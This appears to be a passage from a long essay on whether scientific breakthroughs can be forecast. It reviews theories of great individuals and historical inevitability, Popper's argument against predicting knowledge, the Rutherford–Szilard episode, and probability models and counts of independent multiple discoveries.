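Plekhanov is right that a singleton, a discovery made by only one person, need not have depended on that person. But he says only "might", and his point does not prove that a second discoverer was close. He also accepted that individuals could change when events happened. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, he wrote, Robespierre's party would still have lost power, though perhaps in a different month. With a more peaceful general in Napoleon's place, Louis-Philippe might have become king in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. Plekhanov counted such changes among the "individual features" of events, which do not alter their general trend. Although he was one of the firmest believers in general causes, he largely agreed with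 Mill about timing.

He also made an exception that matters more for breakthroughs than for politics, though he didn't develop it. In his theory, the trend of history ultimately depends on a society's productive forces, meaning its means of producing goods. He wrote that individuals cannot directly alter these forces, except perhaps through a talent for "technical improvements, discoveries and inventions". If that exception holds, individual inventors can influence the productive forces, which his theory says drive history without depending on any particular person.

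Kroeber made much bolder claims about dates. He thought natural selection was "destined to come almost precisely when it did come". He argued that if Darwin had been born fifty years later, Wallace would have anticipated him, and that if he had been born fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea or failed to interest anyone in it. Even if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin had fallen mortally ill before publishing, Kroeber thought others close behind them would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time". That phrase is no more useful to a forecaster than Mill's "longer or shorter period". Kroeber also did not name these others, and the fact that two people made the discovery does not show how soon a third would have made it.

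Kroeber's favourite case was heredity. Gregor Mendel had worked out the basic rules from experiments with peas by 1865, but biologists ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak announced the same rules within weeks of each other. Kroeber held that without these three, others would have announced them within another year, and that the discovery dates from 1900 because "it could have been discovered only then". But Mendel had discovered the rules 35 years earlier. Kroeber avoids this problem by counting a discovery only when the world is ready to use it, which turns a claim about discovery into a claim about acceptance. The close timing in 1900 is also less striking than it looks, because Correns hurried into print after seeing a paper by de Vries. The case does suggest that the discovery rate was high by 1900, but it may have been very low in 1865, even though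 Mendel had everything he needed.

James was equally extreme in the other direction. The idea of a new scientific law, he wrote, "flashes out of one brain, and no other". Taken literally, this cannot be true of natural selection, which occurred to both Darwin and Wallace, and James himself quoted Wallace in the same lecture. His comparison with Darwin's variations suggests a more plausible view, that a rare idea can occur to more than one of the many people thinking about the same problem, just as a rare variation can occur more than once in a large population. Discovery would then be like the search by a thousand laboratories, where the date was uncertain although no one laboratory mattered.

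### Hook's fork in the road

The American philosopher Sidney Hook looked for a middle position in *The Hero in History* (1943). He accepted that general causes often leave no real choice, but thought that history sometimes reaches a fork. An *eventful* person greatly changes the course of later developments by acting at a fork. That person may need no special gift, since anybody passing could have done what the boy in the story did when he saved his town by putting a finger in the leaking dike. An *event-making* person has the same kind of effect because of outstanding intelligence, will or character. He finds a fork but also helps to create it, and he improves the odds of the path he prefers.

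Hook's test case was Lenin. Lenin had caused neither the First World War nor the fall of the tsar in early 1917, which had opened several possible futures for Russia. He returned from exile that April and won over the Bolshevik party, many of whose leaders had been ready to tolerate the new government. In October he pressed for an armed seizure of power, although two of his closest colleagues, Zinoviev and Kamenev, opposed it. Hook concluded that the October Revolution would not have happened without Lenin, which makes Lenin event-making. Plekhanov's substitute is hard to find in this case, because other leading Bolsheviks either resisted the plan or lacked Lenin's authority over the party, and the opportunity might have passed within months.

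Mendel had outstanding ability, but biology in 1899 would have looked much the same without him, so up to that date he was neither eventful nor event-making in Hook's sense. Carl Nägeli, an eminent botanist with whom Mendel corresponded, saw little in the work. If Nägeli had championed it in 1866, genetics might have begun a generation sooner. In that case Nägeli would have been eventful but not event-making, because his influence would have come from his standing rather than any special gift.

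He might not meet Hook's definition, which requires a *different course*, because genetics would presumably have reached the same results, only earlier. Hook's distinction works for whether a breakthrough happens and what form it takes, where the alternatives lead to different outcomes. It doesn't clearly cover someone who brings about the same outcome thirty years sooner. Applying it to dates would require deciding how many years count as a difference, and that depends on the purpose.

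### Whether science differs from politics and art

In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir (1917) sympathised with much of Kroeber's essay but thought Kroeber had chosen his examples shrewdly. Sapir agreed that there is "a certain general inevitability" in invention and scientific theory. He attributed most of it to the fixed nature of the objective world, which keeps the growth of knowledge on narrow paths, and less to any social force. He saw no such constraint in religion, art or politics, where much can depend on one person's temperament. He asked, for example, whether New Orleans would administer the law as it does if Napoleon had never existed.

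The best reason to expect individuals to matter less in science is that scientists all study the same fixed world. This mainly explains why their discoveries take the same form. Anyone who correctly measures the speed of light in a vacuum will get the same figure, whatever their temperament. But the figure was also the same in 1400, when nobody could measure it, so a fixed world doesn't explain when scientists will start looking for a result or find it.

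A law of nature remains available to be discovered, so if one person fails to find it, others can still try, provided that a society capable of finding it survives. Losing a scientist is therefore more likely to delay the date of a discovery than to prevent it. A political opening like that of 1917 can close for good, so if the right leader is missing, the change may never come.

Politics and science also differ in how they replace people. When a head of government dies, somebody takes over within days but may use the office quite differently. A scientist's problem may go untouched for years after their death, though whoever solves it should find a compatible answer. In art, a particular work may have no substitute. Plekhanov maintained that Renaissance art would have kept its general trend if Raphael, Michelangelo and Leonardo had died in infancy, though it would have been less perfect.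 That is a reasonable claim about a style, but it doesn't imply that somebody else would have painted the Sistine ceiling.

These differences may also explain a disagreement about modern societies. Spencer thought the great-man theory was roughly true of early societies at war but false of complex ones, and Mill also expected individuals to matter less as civilisation advanced. Sapir expected the opposite, because larger populations produce more striking personalities. Both views could be right, since a larger population gives science more people who can replace one another, while in art or religion each outstanding person may add something that no one else would have.

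In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), Ian Hacking made the point about nature more precise. He asked whether, if a scientific investigation has reached correct results, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain or imply them. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thought that intelligent aliens anywhere would arrive at the same system of physics as ours. The sociologist Andrew Pickering, in his history of the quark, argued that physicists could have built a successful science without quarks. The historical record can hardly settle this, because physicists across the world have long learned from the same papers, and there is no separate physics to compare with ours.

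Even if the answer to Hacking's question is a firm yes, we can't infer when discoveries will happen, since Glashow's aliens might need a million years longer than we did. We can't infer their order either, since two sciences could reach the same results by different routes. A no would be a problem for some forecasts. If a successful physics need not contain quarks, a forecaster who asks when another society will discover them may be asking about something it will never look for. It would be safer to ask when that society will be able to predict the result of a particular experiment, because different theories could lead to the same prediction.

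The table sets out what each position implies for order and date. The last column gives evidence that would tell against it.

| Position | Claim about order | Claim about date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlyle: great people make history | Little | The age waits for its hero, perhaps in vain | Different people often produce the same change within a few years |
| Spencer: society makes the great person | Tools and knowledge must come first | An earliest date only | Someone makes an advance without its supposed prerequisites |
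| James: genius varies by chance, society selects | Earlier choices and tools limit what can succeed | Unpredictable; the right leader can speed change greatly | Talent and new ideas reliably follow measurable conditions |
| Kroeber: civilisation produces the discovery | Each discovery needs a prepared civilisation | Close to the actual date, whoever is alive | Long delays after the loss of a discoverer in a prepared field |
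| Plekhanov: someone fills the vacant place | Productive forces set the trend | Individuals shift it by months or years | One person's death changes the trend itself |
| Hook: individuals matter at forks | Usually set by general causes | Not separately treated | Likely substitutes would have acted the same way at the supposed forks |
| Sapir: the objective world guides science | Fairly fixed in science, much less so in art and religion | None | Separate, successful sciences of the same subject reach incompatible results |

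## Can knowledge that does not yet exist be predicted?

Mill, Comte and Spencer expected a science of society to forecast at least the order of changes. The philosopher Karl Popper thought they were wrong in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked what he called historicism, the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history. He argued that historicists mistake trends for laws, and that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. If the claim about knowledge holds without exception, better data or methods will never let anyone forecast a breakthrough.

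### Trends and laws

Scientists can test a law of nature on new cases, but human history has happened only once. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper compares it to a single caterpillar. Someone who had only watched that caterpillar, however closely, could not learn that it would become a butterfly. In a unique process, historians find trends, such as population growth, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. Popper, whose targets included Mill's laws of succession, warned that a trend that has held for centuries can change within a decade.

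Mill had partly answered this in chapter X of Book VI, where he denied that the succession of social states could have an independent law. He argued that a regularity found in history is only an empirical law until someone derives it from the laws of human nature and the circumstances in which people live. Until then, people can trust it only for cases very close to those they have observed. For example, algebra came before calculus in Europe, but that is a good reason to expect the same order elsewhere only if people cannot follow calculus without algebra.

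Popper knew about this requirement and thought it was not enough. Human nature was much the same in centuries with little science as in centuries with a great deal, so it cannot explain scientific progress on its own. He argued that someone could stop that progress by closing the laboratories, suppressing the journals and conferences, and shutting the universities. Mill could accept all this, since his derivation includes circumstances. His reply works fairly well for the order of discoveries, because calculus still needs algebra after a government cuts the mathematics budget. It helps much less with their pace, which depends on conditions that one budget can change.

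Forecasters can extend a trend without contradicting Popper's argument, but they also have to estimate how long the trend's conditions will last. If those conditions have a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, the trend has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifty.

Some of Popper's opponents had never claimed to predict dates. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that Marxists could foresee the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not claim to know the "velocity of the social processes". *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of Popper's book in *Partisan Review*, asked who had actually held the view he was refuting.

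### What we shall know only tomorrow

Popper had worked out the main arguments of the book by 1935. As Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method that bore no fruit. In the preface of 1957, he claimed to have refuted it on strictly logical grounds. The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
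2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible.

Step 1 is hard to deny, but a forecaster of breakthroughs can ignore it. A breakthrough is a growth of knowledge, so step 2 alone would rule out the forecast.

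Step 3 is too broad as stated. A demographer can estimate how many thirty-year-olds a country will have in 25 years, because those people are about five years old now and few likely discoveries would change the figure much. Popper accepted this kind of limit, saying that his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might influence the events in question. Steps 4 and 5 concern a theory of history as a whole, which isn't needed to estimate when one laboratory will finish one experiment.

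That leaves step 2, which Popper called decisive. He defended it briefly by saying that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but admitted this was not yet a proof. His longer argument was that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would get the answer too late for it to count as a prediction. He applied the same reasoning to whole societies of predictors.

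Step 2 covers everything about the growth of knowledge, including dates, but Popper's reasons apply only to its content. Dates can be easier to forecast. For example, someone who knows how fast a computer works can say that it will reach the trillionth digit of pi on Thursday, but cannot say what the digit will be without calculating it or finding somebody who has.

The argument also applies only to predicting one's own results. In 1670, Newton could have foreseen much of what Leibniz would find, because he had already found it himself. But this exception is little help in predicting discoveries that no one has made.

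Popper's argument allows for forecasts of when a mathematical conjecture will be proved. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician in 1980 could have given a 30 per cent chance that somebody would prove this by 2000, perhaps based on how long similar conjectures had stayed open, without knowing any part of the proof that Wiles and Taylor later completed.

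If a forecaster had known for certain that a valid proof of Fermat's conjecture would appear by 2000, she would already have known that the conjecture was true, though not why. Popper's principle therefore rules out forecasting a proof with certainty while nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, but it allows a forecaster to give a probability. She can also forecast that somebody will settle the conjecture, by a proof or a counterexample, without having an opinion about which it will be.

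The principle also does not rule out forecasting the number of discoveries in a field. As with Mill's murder figures, a steady yearly total is a guide to next year's, even if nobody can describe a single case in advance. Over longer periods, it matters what the discoveries are, because one of next year's might be an instrument that doubles the output of every year after it. The conditions behind the trend would then have changed, which is the problem Popper raised about trends.

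### The wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre drew on Popper for an example set in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. The example is part of his wider argument against the predictive claims of social science. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* describes the four sources of unpredictability he found in human affairs, which include the game-like nature of social life and small accidents that nobody can account for in advance.

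The speaker could have avoided the problem by predicting what the invention would do, for example that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that now took ten people. His companion could have understood this, and later checked it, without knowing anything about rims or axles. But a sledge pulled by a tame ox would also have made the prediction come true. A broader description is easier to give beforehand, but more inventions could satisfy it.

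This suggests a stricter test for a specifiable target, which is that people must be able to say beforehand, without already having the advance, how they would recognise success. Powered flight passes, because anyone in 1850 could have asked when a heavier-than-air machine would take off under its own power with a person aboard, stay under control and land safely. A stated conjecture also passes, since mathematicians broadly agree on what a proof is. Natural selection fails, because specifying it would have required already having the idea. The broader question of when somebody would explain the origin of species is not much better. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had published an explanation in 1809, so a forecaster would have needed to say in advance whether that kind of answer counted.

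People can know what they are trying to invent and still be bad at predicting when it will arrive. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an online essay on famous errors of this kind, suggests that he may have misremembered the remark or made it in a moment of frustration. Even so, the brothers had a clear goal and knew as much about flight as anyone alive.

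### A borderline case: energy from the atom

People imagined the large-scale release of atomic energy long before they knew how it would work. H. G. Wells described atomic power and atomic bombs in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913, and placed the key discovery in 1933. His readers could have recognised a city running on atomic energy without being able to describe nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann detected in Berlin only in 1938.

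In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in London, came up with a partly correct description of a nuclear chain reaction. He reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass could sustain the reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and had it kept secret. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the patent does not describe a bomb and barely describes a reactor. Its main example is a chain in which carbon and beryllium exchange single neutrons and pairs of neutrons. This would have released about a hundredth as much energy per reaction as fission, and it relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. A draft of March 1934 came closer and mentioned uranium and thorium, but Szilard removed that passage. He had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed. Wellerstein thinks that it was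 reasonable to dismiss the scheme in 1934, but that the scheme left Szilard uniquely ready when he heard about fission.

So by 1913 a forecaster could specify atomic energy as an effect, but could not specify fission. Szilard's idea falls in between, because he could state the condition that an element would have to meet without knowing whether any did. After the discovery of fission, physicists could try to measure whether uranium met it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. This does not show that he judged badly, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

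### Rutherford's moonshine

A forecast about people, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect the event it predicts. Popper called this the Oedipus effect. In his example, a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall leads investors to sell on the third day, which brings the fall forward. Forecasts of discoveries can also affect outcomes, by attracting researchers to a problem, discouraging them, or provoking one of them.

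The standard example is Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, he spoke to the British Association in Leicester about transforming one element into another. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, which reported him saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in these transformations "was talking moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and was still thinking about it at a traffic light on Southampton Row when he had the idea of the chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September, but Szilard's own recollection was vaguer and historians dispute the day.

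Reports differ on what Rutherford predicted. Backreaction argues that he was right about the method he was discussing, which fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than it released. Badash (1986) has him speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), contains no such limit. In the version his biographer A. S. Eve printed in 1939, Rutherford said that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. If he said that, he made a long-range forecast that was wrong.

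Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that the energy would be released before people had learned to live in peace. But the *Nature* report of his address calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", which is odd if he wanted to hide the idea.

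Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the risks of advanced AI, cite the episode as a warning against trusting experts who say that a technology is impossible or far away. *Failures in technology forecasting?* replies that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the speech provoked Szilard's idea and so it was no coincidence that the idea came the next day. The essay also objects that people who look for experts' mistakes will find a few whether experts are wrong 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. One commenter answered that technology looks even less predictable if a forecast can provoke its own refutation, since Rutherford could hardly have expected that to happen. The commenter is right about predictability, but the objection about selected examples stands, because one striking error cannot show how often experts are wrong.

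Both sides may exaggerate how much the speech changed. Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949, so it cannot have led Hahn and Strassmann to fission. Without Szilard, they would presumably have discovered fission at about the same time, and a forecast that atomic energy would never be useful would still have looked doubtful by 1939. His reaction to Rutherford could have hastened the first reactor mainly through what he did after the discovery of fission, when he had a five-year head start.

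A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose that optimistic forecasts attract money, so that the average wait for an advance is six years plus half the wait she announces. If she announces twenty years, the average wait will be sixteen, and if she announces six, it will be nine. If she announces twelve, it will be twelve, so that forecast is right on average. This works only if she knows how the field as a whole will respond. Rutherford would have had to predict how a single reader, Leo Szilard, would respond to a newspaper report of his remarks on atomic power.

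## Independent discovery and how long a replacement would take

How much Szilard's idea at the traffic light mattered depends on how soon somebody else would have thought of a chain reaction. Macaulay and Mill disagreed about how long it would have taken others to make Newton's discoveries, and Kroeber guessed that others would have replaced Darwin and Wallace "immediately". None of them had a way to calculate the delay. A simple model shows what they would have needed to know.

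### Adding up the searchers

Suppose that the prerequisites for a discovery exist and that several people are looking for it. Searcher *i* has a yearly discovery rate *h*ᵢ. If the searchers work separately, their rates add up to a total, Λ (the Greek letter lambda):

Λ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

If the rates stay constant, the average wait for the discovery is 1/Λ years. Without searcher X, the total rate falls to Λ − *h*ₓ, so the average wait becomes 1/(Λ − *h*ₓ) years.

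If Λ is 0.10, the chance of discovery in any one year is just under 10 per cent. If X accounts for half of Λ, the average wait is 10 years with X and 20 years without, so before anyone has succeeded, X can expect to bring the discovery forward by 10 years.

Historians usually start from the fact that X made the discovery, say in 1900, and ask how much later it would have come if X had died the year before. The others had not succeeded by 1900, and with constant rates their years of failure don't shorten the wait that remains. It still averages 1/(Λ − *h*ₓ), or 20 years, so without X the discovery would have come in about 1920 on average. This is consistent with the figure of 10 years, which also averages in the half of cases where somebody else gets there first and removing X causes no delay.

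With an average delay of 20 years, there is one chance in ten that somebody else would have succeeded within about two years, and one in ten that it would have taken more than 46. A single case is therefore weak evidence about the average. Leibniz's nine years after Newton would be unsurprising whether the average delay for such discoveries was 5 years or 40.

The model assumes constant rates, independent searchers and no copying, and all three assumptions can fail. Rates rise when a new instrument or result makes a problem easier. If the other searchers' rate in the example stayed at 0.05 for ten years and then jumped to 0.50, the average delay would fall from 20 years to about nine. Rates can also fall if the money runs out or researchers lose interest in the subject.

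The searchers are not independent if X affects what the others do. Rivals may avoid a problem because they know X is working on it. Removing X would then raise their rates, and the model would overstate the delay. If X teaches the others or shares data with them, removing X would lower their rates, and the model would understate the delay.

Copying matters because the model counts only people who would have succeeded unaided. The search stops once X publishes, so the only evidence of how fast the others were progressing comes from the time between X's success and the news reaching them. If the others have a combined rate of 0.05 a year and the news takes a year to reach them, the chance that at least one of them succeeds before then is about 5 per cent. If the news takes 39 years, the time from Newton's first work on calculus to the publication of his method under his own name, the chance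 is about 86 per cent.

The share of discoveries that are multiples therefore depends on both how fast other researchers are working and how slowly news travels. A period with slow post and secretive scholars should have many multiples, even if a replacement would usually take decades to make the same discovery.

### A century of lists

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to the technology writer Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions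 are in place, and do not depend on a single inventor. But they also thought that nobody could know inventions in advance, so inevitability was of little use to a forecaster.

Some of the best-known independent discoveries happened very close together. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, according to a (Roughly) Daily (2025) post quoting the writer Brian Potter. Such a small gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a replacement was never more than a day away, because people remember close finishes. Even if every invention had rivals who succeeded at a combined rate of only 0.05 per year, about one in 7,000 would have a rival who succeeded within a day, so anyone who looked through enough inventions would find some.

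The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1961) argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that singletons, not multiples, need a special explanation, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that his collection contained 264 cases.

Merton also argued that scientists hurry to publish and quarrel over who was first, which would make little sense if they had no rivals. The historian Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible reasons for thinking that singletons are multiples that somebody forestalled. Merton's later article *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) showed that even scientists with a reputation for not caring about priority often did care. Harvey Cushing, for example, called the surgeon W.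 S. Halsted indifferent to priority, yet Halsted wrote in a letter that he had anticipated all of another surgeon's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Such behaviour is good evidence that scientists believe they have rivals, but not that the rivals are close, since someone with a 3 per cent chance of losing several years' work to a competitor already has a reason to hurry.

Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that others later found independently. Such secret work is more informative than a close race because others keep searching, and the delay shows how long they took to find the same result. In the early 1770s Cavendish found that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, about a dozen years later. In 1781 Cavendish also found the relation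 between current and voltage that Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827.

Published work can have the same effect if people in other fields do not notice it. *Re-inventing Willis* collects mathematical models that scientists overlooked and later rediscovered. A model of how family lines grow or die out dates from 1845 to 1847. Francis Galton and Henry Watson rediscovered it nearly thirty years later, and others did so several more times between 1922 and 1947. Udny Yule published another model in 1925, which Enrico Fermi rediscovered in 1949. Herbert Simon published a model in 1955 that was next rediscovered 37 years later. These delays are much longer than Macaulay's "short time". The sample is also biased, because it leaves out results that nobody has rediscovered. If many such results exist, the typical delay is longer still.

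By 1963 Merton had qualified his view that discoveries are inevitable. It is clear from the record that if one co-discoverer had failed, another would have succeeded. But he wrote that this inevitability holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified, because historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many people tried and failed. He thought a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time, if few enough people were working on it.

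He concluded that research funders, who often try to avoid paying two teams for the same work, may save money this way on routine problems but lose protection against long delays on hard ones. Suppose each team has a discovery rate of 0.02 a year. With ten teams, the average wait is five years, and the chance of waiting more than twenty is about 2 per cent. With one team, the average wait is fifty years, and the chance of waiting more than twenty is 67 per cent.

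Merton still believed in genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. Mill had conceded something similar about Newton's successors. In the model, a genius has a high rate on many problems at once. Suppose a physicist has a rate of 0.05 on each of thirty problems, and everybody else together also has a rate of 0.05 on each. Without her, each discovery she made would have come 20 years later on average, the same delay as for a lesser scientist who had that rate on only one of the problems. Losing her would still hurt the field much more, because many discoveries would be late at the same time.

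### The discoveries nobody makes

Multiples can be frequent even if discoveries are not nearly inevitable, as the arithmetic of chance shows. In *Creativity in Science*, the psychologist Simonton (2004) describes four ways to explain scientific creativity: logic, genius, chance and the spirit of the times. He argues that chance should come first and that the other three fit within it. He had examined how well the Poisson distribution describes independent discoveries in an earlier study in 1978. This distribution gives the probability of each number of events when events happen independently at a known average rate.

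Suppose there is a large stock of possible discoveries, all equally hard, with an average of one independent discoverer each over some period. By the Poisson formula, 37 per cent will have no discoverer, 37 per cent will have one, 18 per cent will have two and 8 per cent will have three or more. Among the discoveries that people do make, 58 per cent will be singletons and 42 per cent will be multiples. A historian of that period might well call discovery inevitable because so many discoveries were multiples, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were not made.

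The proportions change with the average:

| Average number of discoverers | Possible discoveries nobody makes | Singletons among those made | Multiples among those made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% | 84% |

People make nearly every possible discovery only when the average reaches about three, and by then singletons are rare. A list of multiples cannot show which row is closest to the truth, because it leaves out singletons and the discoveries that nobody made. Ogburn and Thomas could have collected their 148 cases whether multiples were 1 per cent of all inventions or half of them.

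The discoveries that "nobody makes" are those missed in one period, and a later generation may make them. So the calculation does not refute the view that every true result will eventually be found. But a forecaster needs to know what will be found in particular decades, and a decade with many multiples can still leave a great deal undiscovered.

The table also assumes that all possible discoveries are equally likely, which they are not. Li and colleagues compared the Poisson curve with four collections: Merton's cases, a set of 1,434 multiples that they credit to Simonton, 880 cases from protein research and 624 that they identified themselves. In all four, discoveries with many independent discoverers were more common than the curve predicts. Li and colleagues concluded that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that discoveries are inevitable.

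The claim about inevitability doesn't follow. One would expect a long tail if some possible discoveries attract far more searchers than others, and this unevenness makes both multiples and missed discoveries more common. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half an average of 0.2, so that the overall average is still one. Multiples then make up 55 per cent of the discoveries made, compared with 42 per cent when every possible discovery has an average of one. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes also rises, from 37 to 49 per cent.

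### Whether two people found the same thing

Any count of multiples depends on what the compiler treats as the same discovery. *Multiple Discovery*, an encyclopedia entry (Ione, 1999), defines a multiple as two or more people independently expressing a "similar" theory, form, model or invention, which leaves the compiler to judge how similar they must be.

Compilers of lists of independent inventions disagree about who invented the steamboat. Ogburn and Thomas named Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symington. Simonton's list of the most frequently named candidates includes Fitch but not Fulton or Stevens. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran a steamboat on the Saône in 1783, and Robert Fulton started a regular service on the Hudson in 1807. Fulton was 24 years late if the invention was any boat that moves by steam, but Jouffroy had not invented it if the boat also had to make money. The anthropologist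 Leslie White thought the idea of combining a boat and an engine took so little intelligence that an ape could do it. He may have been right about the idea, but the inventors' boats used different means of propulsion, and most were commercial failures.

Describing a discovery more loosely produces more multiples and shorter delays, just as describing MacIntyre's wheel more loosely made it easier to predict. For forecasting, the right description is the one in the question. If the question is when steamboats will carry paying passengers, only boats that did so count as replacements for each other.

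Researchers can now search millions of papers for multiples by computer, but they still have to decide what counts as the same discovery. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, a score between −1 and 1 that is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it drew on. They selected 12,564 papers with a high score and at least 100 citations, and counted those that displaced the same earlier paper as multiples. They call such papers "functionally equivalent" because they address similar problems and start from the same idea.

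This method picks out some real multiples, such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's independent proofs in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. But Li and colleagues also describe a 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz as displacing the work of Stanley Milgram. Milgram had asked people in the 1960s to pass letters along chains of acquaintances, while Watts and Strogatz built a mathematical model of networks. If work this different counts as equivalent, most scientific work will seem replaceable. To support the method, the team showed that a disruptive paper and the paper it displaces share a field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random pairs. However, they used only 292 fields to cover all of science, and two papers in molecular biology may have little else in common.

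In their example from genetics, James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published evidence for a double helix in the same issue of *Nature*. Li and colleagues treat the two papers as independent, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they built their model. The case is reasonable evidence that others would soon have found the structure without Watson and Crick, but much weaker evidence that it would have been found soon without Franklin.

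The disruption index can also hide real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later papers that cite both appear to rely on older work. In the extreme case, that one citation moves the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. Their alternative measure represents each paper by two positions in an abstract space, one based on the work it drew on and one on the work that followed. Papers that made the same breakthrough should have nearly the same second position. They found that the ten papers on which their measure and the disruption index disagreed most all belonged to a simultaneous breakthrough of some kind.

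But their definition of "simultaneous" includes cases in which the same people published one result in two papers. A researcher using this method to count multiples would first have to remove those cases.

### Counting multiples as a share of all discoveries

To learn how common multiples are, researchers have to count them against all the discoveries in a field, including the obscure ones. The economist Clancy reviews five such attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*

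The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who in 1966 asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether other people had beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said this had happened at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent, or about 23 people, said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the risk about 2.5 per cent per project. This is consistent with the career figure, because somebody who runs that risk on each of 40 projects has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once. This may be why scientists think of multiples as normal, although very few of their own results are known to have been found by someone else as well.

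The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually have to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before they can publish it. The bank normally keeps the structure confidential until publication, so its records show when two teams independently finished work on closely related proteins. According to Clancy, who used the 2020 version of their study (published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The count leaves out teams that gave up when they heard about a rival, so it may understate how many replacements were available, but it may also be too high because closely related proteins are not always the same protein.

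Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, usually because someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in later years, 197 (5.6 per cent) entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared authors, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more accurate.

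Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that other scientists often cite together in the same brackets, which tends to happen when two teams share the credit for a finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or one pair for every 2,700 papers. But his method only works when a paper has enough citations and the full text of enough later papers is available. If one PubMed paper in ten meets these conditions, there is one pair for every 270 eligible papers, and if one in a hundred does, one for every 27. The data are useful for studying multiples but are a poor guide to how common multiples are.

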